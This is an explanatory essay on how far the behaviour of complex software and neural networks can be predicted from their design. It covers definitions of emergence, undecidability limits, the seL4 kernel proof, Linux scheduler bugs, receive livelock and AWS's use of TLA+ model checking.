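# Predicting the behaviour of complex software and neural networks from their design

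## What predicting behaviour from a design means

Predicting a computer system's behaviour from its design means working out what it will do from the decisions its builders made, before anyone runs it. Programmers do this all the time with small programs. A careful reader of a twenty-line sorting routine can tell what it will do with any list. Nobody can do it completely for an operating system, which shares one machine's processor, memory and devices among many programs, or for a distributed database, which keeps data on many machines that exchange messages. Banks and hospitals depend on these systems even though they hang, slow down and lose data in ways their designers did not expect.

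Nolan (2019), in *Complex*, discusses a job description that required engineers to predict the behaviour of complex systems. She remarks that some readers will find this reasonable and others will find it a contradiction in terms. In everyday speech, "complex" means having many parts, and a person can potentially understand something complex in this sense with effort. Engineers also use the word in a technical sense, and effort may not be enough to understand a system that is complex in that sense.

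People already rely on operating systems that nobody can fully predict. Large neural networks, the systems behind current chatbots and coding assistants, have also surprised their builders. It is hard to say whether their unpredictability is new, because "predict", "design" and "emergent" each have several meanings.

### Designs, specifications and parts

A system's design is what its builders decide before it runs. For conventional software, meaning programs whose steps somebody wrote out as instructions, the design consists of the structure, the algorithms and the code. A specification is a statement of what the system must do, precise enough to check its behaviour against. "The database should be reliable" is too vague to be a specification, but "Once the database has confirmed a write, every later read returns that write or a newer one" is precise enough if "later" is defined, which takes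 some care when several machines are involved.

Analysing a system means deriving what it will do from its design, code or weights, without relying on a sample of runs. Testing it means running it on chosen or sampled inputs and inferring from the results how it will behave on others. Simulating it means running a model of it, step by step, in place of the system. An exact simulation from one starting state shows what the system will do from that state, but using the result to draw conclusions about other starting states is testing.

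A component is a part that engineers can describe and check separately, and composition is the joining of components so that they run together and affect one another. Much of the difficulty in predicting behaviour comes from composition. In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues describe a seat-reservation program with two locks, one for the money and one for the seats. A lock lets only one process (one running program) at a time carry out the steps it guards, while the others wait. Type A processes take the money lock and then, still holding it, the seat lock. Type B processes take the two locks in the opposite order. Any number of processes of the same type can run together without trouble. If both types run at once, a type A process will occasionally take the money lock just as a type B process takes the seat lock. Each then waits forever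 for the lock that the other holds, which engineers call a deadlock. When deadlock first appeared, nobody could explain it, and a full explanation came only around 1970.

Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* describes two ways a system can fail even though engineers have verified its components and the design that joins them. First, they may have proved properties P, Q and R but never thought of a property S that they also needed. A self-driving car must avoid collisions, for example, but "collision" has no meaning for the brakes or the steering taken separately. Second, they may have missed an interaction. Suppose they prove that components A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q. Some behaviour of C, perhaps a way of failing, may still disturb how A and B interact, so that P no longer holds when all three run together. Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal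 Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

### How a neural network is made

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The builders choose the architecture, which is the number of units and how they connect. They also choose the training data and a loss, which is the number that training reduces. For a language model, the loss is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start as random values. A training program feeds text through the network, computes the loss L and works out how L would change if each weight w rose slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers L, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small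 step size. The program repeats this cycle a very large number of times. The design of a neural network therefore consists of its architecture, training objective, data and training procedure. The finished network's behaviour depends on the weights that training produces. A large model has billions of them, and nobody chose them individually.

The full design of conventional software includes the code, so anyone who has the design has the program. With a neural network, someone might try to predict behaviour either before training, from the design alone, or after training, from the design and the weights.

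The individual steps a trained network performs are well understood. Havlík (2025) notes in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that a network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, giving the same output for the same input. A chatbot's answers vary mostly because it is designed to choose randomly among likely tokens, though small rounding differences in the hardware add a little more variation. Training is much more sensitive to small changes. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) in which changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could have the same effect as redrawing all the starting weights. Such a change affects which network training produces, but all the possible networks could still make about the same number of errors.

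### What "emergent" means

People often call a system's behaviour emergent when it surprises the builders. Notions of emergence are varied and contested, as the philosopher Mark Bedau has written, and some conflict with each other.

Mogul (2006), in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, calls the behaviour of a complex system emergent when it is not easily predictable from the behaviour of the system's components. One of his examples is the Ethernet capture effect. When two computers sharing a cable transmit at once, their messages collide, and each waits a random time before trying again. A computer's range of possible waits grows with each consecutive collision and shrinks back after a success, so the computer that has just got through tends to get through again and can shut the other out for long stretches. Both computers follow the protocol correctly, but the result is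 unfair, and unfairness is a relation between the two computers rather than a fault in either one.

Some students who discussed Mogul's paper in a 2009 Brown University course were unconvinced. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, objected that ants and car drivers act with no view of the whole, while software generally has an author with one. On that view, an architect who fails to predict a system's behaviour has simply built a buggy system. James Tavares, in the same class, added that the category would keep changing as programmers learned to avoid old pitfalls. Both objections are strong for deadlock, which programmers now know how to prevent. They are weaker where no author has the global view that Gomez assumes, and Rushby thinks this is now common because engineers build systems out of other systems they don't fully understand.

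Rushby nevertheless shares some of the students' suspicion. He thinks failures of this sort are probably just unexpected, not emergent. He considers emergence relative to the theories people have at the time. For example, a traffic jam looks like something more than the cars in it until someone adds to the model the rule that, in heavy traffic, a fast car stuck behind a slow one has to brake. He thinks all the causes of emergent misbehaviour are forms of ignorance about the requirements, what the components can do, or how they interact.

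Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, wanted a definition of emergence that did not depend on what anyone knows. Take a system S made of small parts, with a rule D that governs how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state P of S is weakly emergent if and only if P can be derived from D and the external conditions (which include the starting state), but only by simulation. His main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. Some starting patterns have an obvious future, such as a two-by-two block, which never changes. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, throws out debris in all directions, and according to Bedau the only way to find out whether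 it grows forever, as far as anyone knows, is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits inside a region of 51 by 109 cells.

Bedau insists that the need to simulate has nothing to do with human limitations. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps, though it would finish sooner. *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, a reply to Bedau, records an objection by Wilson (2013) that a definition based on what one can derive is ultimately about knowledge. Rushby similarly complains that weak emergence looks like another name for behaviour that current theories fail to explain.

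Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a stricter test. They require a coarse-grained description, meaning a small set of summary variables that predicts what the system will do without reference to the underlying details. Surprise or a sudden jump in a test score is not enough. Fluids pass, because an engineer can predict a flow from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without following individual molecules. For a language model, the evidence would have to be summary variables inside the network that explain its behaviour without reference to individual weights. They find the existing evidence provocative and incomplete. Havlík, by contrast, argues that the abilities of language models are genuinely emergent, because they arise from the cooperation of many simple units and nobody can derive them from what the units do singly. Much of this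 disagreement is about the meaning of "emergent", though whether abilities appear abruptly as models grow is a separate dispute. Under the stricter test, a system is emergent if people can predict it at the right level of description, whereas in Mogul's sense it is emergent if they cannot readily predict it from its parts.

Kopetz and colleagues offer another definition, intended to be independent of the observer. A phenomenon of the whole is emergent if it is of a new kind compared with anything the isolated parts do. Deadlock qualifies, since a process running alone never halts forever. A group of clocks that keeps correct time although some of them fail also qualifies, but engineers know in advance how to build one, using at least 3k + 1 clocks to tolerate k faulty ones. Because the definition covers both cases, it doesn't help distinguish predictable designs from unpredictable ones.

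From here on, "emergent behaviour" means, as it does for Mogul, behaviour of a whole system that could not readily be predicted from the behaviour of its parts. Rushby and the students complain that this definition depends on what people know, but that is tolerable in engineering, because an engineer deciding whether to switch a system on needs to know what people can foresee now. *Emergent Properties*, a set of notes on the concept, separates two meanings of "predict", to foresee and to deduce or explain. It treats foresight as less important, since scientists typically devise a theory to explain something they have already observed. Foresight matters more to someone running a hospital database, just as it would have to operators in 1970, who were not helped by an explanation of deadlock once their machines had stopped.

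### Three targets of prediction

Claiming that a system is or isn't predictable means little without specifying what is to be predicted. Let s(x) be what a system s does on input x, where x includes everything external that can vary, such as the timing of messages.

| Target | What one wants to know | For a database | For a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An aggregate quantity | the average of some measure of s(x) over many inputs x | mean response time next month | loss on a large body of new text |
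| A guarantee over all inputs | whether s(x) meets the specification for every permitted x | that a confirmed write never disappears | that no prompt draws out a stored password |
| A particular behaviour | s(x) for one given x | what happens if this machine fails during tonight's backup | the answer to this question |

Predicting one target accurately does not always make it possible to predict another. A system that fails on one input in a million has an average score of 99.9999 per cent, but a guarantee that it never fails would be false. If it handles a billion requests a day, it will fail about a thousand times a day, and the average cannot be used to predict which requests will fail. A guarantee covers only what the specification mentions, so it would not cover a forgotten property such as Rushby's S.

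Whether deadlock is predictable also depends on what is being predicted. Kopetz and colleagues hold that it is fully explainable but unpredictable even in theory, because when two processes request the same lock at the same instant, nobody can say in advance which will get it. This is true of a particular run, but whether the reservation program can ever deadlock is a question about all runs, and a programmer can settle it by reading the code. If every process takes the money lock before the seat lock, then whichever process holds the seat lock already has every lock it needs, so whatever the timing, it finishes and releases both (assuming that the guarded steps end).

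In the Game of Life, aggregate behaviour can be predictable even when individual outcomes are not. A glider is a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally across the grid, and in general nobody can tell whether a random starting pattern will soon produce one except by running it. But Bedau points out that an observer who runs many random patterns can measure the share that do, which is most of them, and state a small law that a random pattern will soon produce a glider with probability k. The law is reliable, but it comes from observation and cannot be used to tell what the next pattern will do. Engineers of large computer systems are often in the same position. In a talk about simulated networks of shared computers, the US standards institute NIST (2013) maintained that global properties can be impossible to predict from detailed analysis of the components, and that people discover them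 by measuring the whole under suitable conditions.

### Limits in principle

Some obstacles to prediction would remain however skilled the engineers were. The most general is a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953: any non-trivial property concerning the behaviour of computer programs is undecidable (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is undecidable if no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly, in finite time, whether the program has it. The theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes, and not to properties of its text, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which is easy to decide.

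The proof rests on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually halts on w. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives roughly the following version. Suppose that some procedure decides property P. Assume that a program that never produces any output lacks P (if it has P, swap the roles below), and pick some program q that has P. Now, for any M and w, write a new program M′ that takes an input y, runs M on w, ignores the result, and computes q on y if that run ever finishes. If M halts on w, M′ behaves exactly like q and so has P. If M does not halt on w, M′ never produces any output and so lacks P. Applying the procedure to M′ would therefore reveal whether M halts on w. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every M and w, so no procedure can decide P.

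*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies the same construction to AI models, with P as the property that a judge function accepts the model's outputs. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that it does not show that each particular function is undecidable. For example, it is easy to prove that a program halts if it just prints 0 for every input. Engineers who want a proof can write the program so that a proof is feasible, as the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel did. They can also use a checker that does not have to settle every case. Many programming languages come with one that rejects some harmless programs so that it never accepts one with a certain kind of error.

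Another reason the theorem bears only loosely on neural networks is that its proof requires programs that can run without limit. A language model with fixed weights that reads a bounded number of tokens, and stops after a bounded number more, has finitely many possible inputs and always halts. In principle someone could test every input, but there are too many to do so in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of only ten tokens. A model that can call other programs and write to external storage, with no cap on the number of steps, comes closer to the theorem's conditions.

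Conventional software can also have too many possible executions to check one by one, and timing is a large part of the reason. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others, and the operating system may switch between threads after almost any step. If two threads have ten steps each, choosing which ten of the twenty places belong to the first thread fixes the ordering, so there are 20!/(10!·10!) = 184,756 orderings. For three threads there are 30!/(10!)³, or about 5.6 trillion. A machine that tried a million orderings per second would need a fifth of a second for two threads, about 64 days for three, and roughly 150 million years for four. There are fewer distinct behaviours than orderings, because steps that touch different data can change places without affecting the result. Still, with so many orderings, a program can pass a large number of test runs and then fail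 in an ordering that none of them produced. Analysis can cover all 5.6 trillion orderings at once, as the argument about taking locks in a fixed order does.

Another limit is the work needed to predict a single run. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if finding its state after n steps takes about as much work as carrying out those steps. Bedau's weak emergence rests on the same idea. He quotes Crutchfield and colleagues (1986), who describe the effort of working out a system's behaviour as roughly proportional to how far ahead one wants to look.

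Many systems have shortcuts that let us predict their behaviour without running them. For example, a program that adds 3 to a counter at every step will have added 3n after n steps. In the Game of Life, some patterns have known shortcuts and others don't, though all follow the same rule. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so an undisturbed glider will move a million cells in four million steps. For the R pentomino, nobody has found anything better than running it. Patterns in the Game of Life can act as logic gates, and Conway proved that they can make up a general-purpose computer, so by Turing's result no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Irreducibility therefore applies only to some systems and some questions about them, and the claim that a particular system is irreducible needs an argument. Such arguments are hard to give.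 The failure so far to find a shortcut for the R pentomino doesn't prove that none exists, and a large program or a trained network is not irreducible merely because it is complicated.

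## Operating systems: what has been proved and what surprised their engineers

The kernel of an operating system is the part with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Most kernels are too large for anyone to prove much about them. The developers of seL4 kept theirs small by running nearly everything they could as ordinary programs outside it. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. The developers wrote that "we can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation". As far as they knew, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

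### How the proof works

Klein and colleagues described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification covers what each operation does but not how. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team generated it from a prototype written in Haskell, which they could run on simulated hardware to try out the design. The most detailed level is the C code, which they wrote by hand for speed.

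The scheduler, the part of the kernel that chooses which thread runs next, shows the difference. In the abstract specification, it may pick any thread that is ready to run or the idle thread, which does nothing. In the executable specification, it searches a set of queues from highest priority to lowest and takes the first ready thread it finds, picking the idle thread only if none is ready. The C code keeps the same queues in arrays and pointers.

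One description refines another if it can do only what the other permits. To prove refinement, the team treated each description as a machine that moves from state to state. They chose a relation R that pairs each state s of the detailed machine with the states σ of the abstract machine that represent the same situation. They then proved, for every kind of step, that if R holds between s and σ and the detailed machine can move from s to s′, the abstract machine can move from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. If the machines start in matching states, the abstract machine can therefore match the detailed one after one step, then after two, and so on for any number. This shows, without listing the runs, that every run of the detailed machine stays within the behaviour the abstract one allows.

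If threads 3 and 7 are ready and thread 7 has the higher priority, the executable specification runs thread 7. The abstract specification allows thread 3, thread 7 or the idle thread to run, so it has a matching step. Refinement doesn't require the executable specification to match every step that the abstract one allows, and the real kernel will never take some of those steps. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract one.

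"Precisely" therefore needs qualifying. The abstract specification alone doesn't determine which thread will run next. The executable specification does, because it leaves open only the hardware's choices. "Every possible situation" is closer to literal. The proof assumes that user programs can change anything they have access to, in any way, so it covers buggy and malicious programs as well as harmless ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, and every call to it eventually returns.

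Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants, conditions that must hold in every state the system can reach. These took about 80 per cent of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. For example, the kernel keeps some threads in a list in which each entry points to the next and to the one before, and every backward pointer has to lead to the right entry. The team had to check the code that edits the list, show that no other code in the kernel could damage it, and keep track of the short stretches in which an edit leaves the list inconsistent.

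### Designing a kernel for proof

The team also designed the kernel so that they could prove properties of it. If three pieces of code, A, X and B, run in that order and the kernel may switch to other work at X, A must leave the system in a state fit for whatever might run next, and whatever runs must leave it in a state fit for B. Each point where the kernel may switch adds many possible orderings that the proof must cover.

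The developers removed most of these points. The version they verified runs on one processor and handles one event at a time. It mostly ignores interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, until the current operation ends. At a few places it checks whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, it backs out of the operation, handles the interrupt and starts the operation again. Nearly all operations are short enough not to need these checks. The exception is deleting an object, which can take any amount of time, so the kernel records its progress and continues from there.

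Device drivers, the programs that operate particular pieces of hardware, run outside the kernel, except the timer driver. The code that decides how to share out memory also runs outside the kernel. This makes the proof easier, but someone still has to check the drivers and the memory manager to show that the whole system is correct.

These restrictions did not make the kernel slow. Sending a message one way took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with hand-written assembly code. However, the team had not yet added the 224-cycle version to the verified code.

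The seL4 proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Of these, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to port the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that someone had forgotten to update. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code checked for a null value instead. Many of these mistakes could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

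The counts of 16 and 144 faults don't measure how good testing can be, because a few student projects are not a systematic search for faults. But Klein and colleagues also found a surprising number of simple typing errors in the executable specification, even though it had been tested fairly well. The deeper errors came out earlier, in the proof that the executable specification refined the abstract one. That proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design.

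Changing verified code can also take a lot of work. One new system call, which bundled several existing calls together, took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to verify. A larger set of features, including interrupts and address spaces, took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. The size of a change is a poor guide to how much work it will take. A new kind of single-use permission for replying to messages affected less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel and took about a person-year to verify.

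Nobody has verified Linux or Windows in the same way, and the effort required is a large part of the reason. Heiser (2026) says in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If that held at larger scales, a specification a thousand times larger would take a million times the effort. Dividing a system into k modules could at best cut the effort to 1/k of the original, and only if the modules interacted little.

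### What the proof assumes

In 2009 the proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, was correct. For some types of processor the project now checks the compiler's output as well. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain:

- The kernel's assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
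- The routines that manage the processor's caches and its record of address translations work, and have no other effect on the kernel.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the machine in a correct initial state.
- The developers identified all the conditions under which the kernel's own view of memory stays consistent. The proof checker doesn't force them to be complete here.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
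- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which they could. The project says this is not the case, since the model leaves out timing.

The developers also assume that the axioms of their logic are consistent and that the proof checker works, but they consider these assumptions much less likely to cause trouble.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. In that time, people have found defects in versions that the proof doesn't cover, such as the multicore version, and small defects in every kind of unverified code in the verified versions, including the start-up code. This is the project's own account, but the defects are where one would expect them if the proof is sound.

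Klein and colleagues accept that the code will have whatever faults its specification has, but they dispute the common objection that a proof like this only moves the errors there. They argue that people are more likely to notice a fault in the abstract specification, because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation. The proof also rules out whole classes of error, such as following a pointer that leads nowhere. The project has since proved that the specification enforces certain security properties, for example that one program can't alter another's data without permission.

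A property like Rushby's S can still be forgotten because, as Heiser notes, people's expectations of a kernel are informal and no proof can cover all of them. So the project still tests verified code to check whether the specification matches what its developers meant.

Heiser reported in March 2026 that the proof still applies only to a kernel running on a single core, one of the separate processors within a modern chip. Support for several cores matters a great deal in practice. At the project's annual meeting, Lewis (2024) called verification with concurrency very hard and set out a plan for a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. Each copy then stays close to the single-core program that the existing proof covers. That work is still in progress.

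Functional correctness guarantees that a call to the seL4 kernel returns, but not how soon. A separate analysis by Heiser's group gives an upper limit on how long kernel operations can take on certain processors. A version of seL4 that lets engineers cap each program's share of processor time is not yet verified, and seL4's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proof of its C code to finish in the third quarter of 2027. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes a proof, still in progress in June, that programs can't learn secrets from timing.

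### The Linux scheduler

The Linux scheduler went wrong in its handling of time and multiple cores. It is supposed to ensure that no core sits idle while a thread waits for its turn on another core. Brief lapses are harmless, and can happen when a thread finishes and leaves its core idle until the scheduler finds it more work. But Lozi, Lepers and colleagues (2016), in *The Linux Scheduler*, found that cores could stay idle for seconds while threads waited.

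Lozi and colleagues studied Linux's Completely Fair Scheduler (CFS), which is simple on one core. It keeps a running total of the time each thread has had, adjusted for priority, and runs the thread with the lowest total. A single shared queue would be slow with many cores, so each core has its own. The queues become uneven, and the kernel has to move threads between them. Comparing every queue with every other takes too long, so the kernel compares groups of cores, and does so as rarely as its developers thought acceptable. Lozi and colleagues found four bugs in this part of the scheduler.

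| Bug | What went wrong | Largest effect measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group Imbalance | A group's average load hid its idle cores | 13 times slower |
| Scheduling Group Construction | The kernel put two distant sets of cores in both of the groups it was comparing, so it saw no difference between them | 27 times slower |
| Overload-on-Wakeup | A waking thread joined a busy set of cores near the thread that woke it, while cores elsewhere were idle | 22 per cent of running time |
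| Missing Scheduling Domains | After someone switched a core off and on again, the kernel stopped moving threads between sets of cores | 138 times slower |

The Group Imbalance bug appeared on a machine with 64 cores, grouped into eight nodes of eight. The researchers were compiling a kernel with 64 threads and running two single-threaded statistics programs, with each of the three jobs in its own terminal session. Linux divides the load it assigns to each thread by the number of threads in the session, so that a session with many threads doesn't crowd out the others. Each statistics thread therefore counted for about 64 times as much load as a compiler thread.

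In a simplified example, a statistics thread has a load of 1 and each compiler thread has a load of 1/64. On one node, a statistics thread occupies one core and the other seven are idle, so the average load per core is 0.125. On another node, each of the eight cores has one compiler thread running and one waiting, so the average is about 0.03. When the balancing code runs on one of the idle cores, it takes no work from the other node because its own node has the higher average, so seven cores stay idle while eight threads wait.

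Lozi and colleagues changed the code to compare groups by their least loaded core instead of their average load. In the example, that means comparing 0 with 0.03, so the idle core takes a thread. On the real machine, the compilation finished 13 per cent sooner and the statistics programs took no longer than before. The fault came from combining two reasonable design choices, dividing load by session and using averages to save time.

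The size of the slowdowns was also hard to predict. The Missing Scheduling Domains bug made a scientific program called lu take 2,196 seconds instead of 16, far more than the eightfold slowdown one might expect from confining its 64 threads to one node out of eight. The threads wait for one another by repeatedly checking a lock. When the thread holding the lock was not running, the others spent their processor time checking it.

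These are extreme cases. With two of the bugs fixed, a commercial database finished a standard set of queries 14 per cent sooner. Lozi and colleagues warned that their patches suited their own workloads and might slow other machines down or waste energy.

Ordinary tests missed the bugs because nothing crashed and every program still gave the right answer. In the database, each idle period lasted only a few hundred milliseconds before moving to a different core, so standard monitoring tools did not show it. Developers usually test Linux's performance by running one application at a time on an otherwise unused machine, which makes the results easier to interpret but excludes the mix of programs that triggered the Group Imbalance bug. Code review also missed the Missing Scheduling Domains bug, which arose when developers dropped a function call while tidying the code.

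Lozi and colleagues found the bugs with a small program that checked the invariant once a second. If it found an idle core and a waiting thread, it watched for another 100 milliseconds and reported a bug only if the scheduler did not correct the problem. The program could have been left running for most workloads, as it would have reduced their performance by less than half a per cent. They judged that the formal methods of 2016 could not have found the bugs, because those methods dealt with one thread at a time and could not distinguish a violation lasting a few milliseconds from one lasting several seconds.

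Linux adopted a new scheduler in 2001 and replaced it with CFS in 2007. Lozi and colleagues expected hardware changes to complicate any clean new design in the same way. In Linux 6.6, released in October 2023, developers replaced the CFS rule for choosing the next thread with EEVDF ("earliest eligible virtual deadline first"). EEVDF picks the thread whose next portion of work is due soonest, considering only threads that have not yet had their fair share of time. This rule chooses among the threads in one core's queue, while the four bugs were in the separate code that spreads threads across cores.

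### Receive livelock

An older failure occurred without any coding mistake. Mogul and Ramakrishnan (1996), in *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-driven Kernel*, studied computers that forward network packets. When a packet arrives, the network hardware interrupts the processor. A short routine, the interrupt handler, fetches the packet and queues it. Lower-priority code later takes the packet from the queue, decides where it should go and passes it on for sending.

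The handler had priority because network hardware in the early 1980s had little memory of its own, and a packet that the processor did not fetch at once might be lost. But if packets arrive fast enough, the processor spends all its time fetching them and never runs the code that forwards them. The queue fills up, and the handler throws away each new packet after doing the work of fetching it, so the machine delivers nothing. Mogul and Ramakrishnan call this receive livelock. It ends when the traffic drops, unlike the metastable failures of distributed databases, which continue after their cause has gone.

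Output falls instead of levelling off because fetching more packets leaves less processor time for forwarding them. Let a be the processor time needed to fetch a packet, and b the time needed for everything else. The machine can forward every packet if no more than 1/(a + b) arrive per second. At a higher rate r, fetching takes up a share r·a of each second and leaves 1 − r·a for forwarding, so the output is (1 − r·a)/b packets per second. This reaches zero when r = 1/a.

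Mogul and Ramakrishnan measured the effect on a workstation that was also running a packet-filtering program. It performed poorly above 2,000 packets per second and forwarded nothing at about 6,000. Putting those two figures into the formula gives about 0.17 milliseconds for a and 0.33 for b. When 4,000 packets arrive per second, the machine should therefore forward only about 1,000, half as many as when 2,000 arrive. The formula is only approximate, because the real handler fetched packets in batches when it was busy.

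Their first fix was to have the interrupt handler do almost nothing except wake a thread, which then carried each packet as far through the system as it could. The system still livelocked. Under heavy traffic the thread never finished processing incoming packets, so it never ran the routine that cleaned up after outgoing ones, and packets piled up in the output queue. This was worse than the original kernel because the machine did more work on each packet before discarding it. Limiting the number of packets the thread could handle before moving on to its other tasks solved the problem, and a limit of 10 to 20 worked well.

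The new kernel performed about as badly as the old one when the filtering program was running, because the filter was an ordinary program and the kernel was too busy handling incoming packets to run it. Mogul and Ramakrishnan made the kernel stop accepting packets when the filter's queue was three-quarters full and start again when it was down to a quarter. A heavily loaded router still left no measurable time for other programs, so they also limited the share of processor time that packets could use. Although they understood the mechanism well by then, they had to run the system to find out where it would get stuck next.

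### Logical behaviour and performance under load

A proof of functional correctness would have caught receive livelock only if the specification had required progress under heavy traffic. seL4's abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick the idle thread even when other threads are ready. A kernel that always did so would satisfy that part of the specification and do no useful work. The executable specification rules this out, but only by fixing a particular scheduling algorithm, and only for one core.

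Performance under load can also be analysed, as the livelock formula shows, but the analysis needs numbers that are not in the code. The values of a and b depend on the processor and the network hardware, and r depends on what other computers send. Mogul and Ramakrishnan recommended leaving the packet limit adjustable because the best value might differ on other machines. Heiser's group had a similar difficulty with seL4. They first worked out limits on its running time for an ARM processor, but the analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. They have since redone it for processors with open-source designs.

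## Distributed databases: errors of ordering and failures that sustain themselves

The machines in a distributed database hold copies of the same data, so the database can keep working when one fails. Messages between them can arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all. When one machine gets no reply from another, its software cannot reliably determine whether the other machine has crashed or is only slow.

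Distributed databases surprise their engineers in two ways. Sometimes events happen in a rare order that the design does not allow for, and the database loses data or stops working. At other times every part does what its designers intended, but the parts create so much work for one another that the system stays slow long after the original problem is gone. Engineers can search a design for bad orderings without knowing how fast anything runs, but to predict overload they also need speeds and quantities, as they did with receive livelock.

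### Searching a design for bad orderings

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, check designs with TLA+, a language based on simple set theory and logic. To model a design, an engineer lists the variables that make up the system's state, the states in which it can start, and the steps that can change one state into another. Some of these steps are events in the system's surroundings, such as a lost message, a failed disk, a restart or an action by a human operator.

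The engineer also writes down the properties the design must have. A safety property rules out an event, such as the database losing data it has confirmed. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as a response to every request.

A program called a model checker then looks for violations. It begins with the starting states and works out every state reachable in one step, then every new state reachable in one more, until there are no new ones. It tests the safety properties in each state, and if one fails, it prints the steps that led there. Liveness properties take more work to check, because the program has to look for runs that go on forever without the required event.

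The seat-reservation program with two locks is a small example. Suppose one type A process and one type B process run forever, each taking its two locks in turn and then releasing both. At any moment a process holds no lock, its first lock or both, which makes nine combinations for the pair. Three of these are impossible because both processes would hold the same lock. A model checker would visit the other six and find that there is no next step from the state in which each process holds only its first lock. This is the deadlock, two steps from the start. Every run, however long, is a path through the same six states, so the search covers all runs. The checker explores each state only once, however many orderings lead to it, so it can handle programs that have far too many orderings to test one by one.

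Even so, a realistic model can have too many states to search, and the number grows quickly with each extra machine or message. Engineers therefore check the design with a few machines and infer that a larger system would not fail in new ways. The seL4 proof did not depend on this inference because it used invariants instead of listing states.

In January 2012 AWS launched DynamoDB, a database that copies customers' data across several data centres. Tim Rath, who created its replication mechanism, tested the code extensively, including with simulated message loss and reordering. He also wrote informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. Running the model checker on ten eight-core machines, he found that the database could lose data if a particular series of failures and recoveries was interleaved with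 other work. The shortest sequence that produced the loss had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the bug, and Rath was convinced that more reviews and tests would not have found it.

A tester is unlikely to find a particular 35-step sequence by chance, but it can still occur in a busy system. S3, the AWS file-storage service, was already handling 1.1 million requests per second at busy times. At that rate, a one-in-a-trillion event happens about every eleven days.

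Newcombe and colleagues list results for several systems. EBS, in the table, provides virtual disks, and the lock manager is an internal AWS service.

| Part of the system | Lines in the model | What the engineers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S3: network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3: moving data in the background | 645 | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
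| DynamoDB: replication and group membership | 939 | Three bugs |
| EBS: managing volumes | 102 | Three bugs |
| Lock manager: a shared data structure | 223 | Nothing, though it had a liveness bug and they had not checked liveness |
| Lock manager: replication and reconfiguration | 318 | One bug, and confirmation that an optimisation was safe |

Bogdan Munteanu, an engineer on S3, modelled an algorithm with a bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found the bug in seconds. When he added the fix his team had already designed and reviewed, the checker found a different sequence of steps that led to the same problem. A stronger fix passed the check. In another case, two engineers independently wrote very different models of one algorithm and found the same bug, which suggests that the results do not depend much on the modeller's style.

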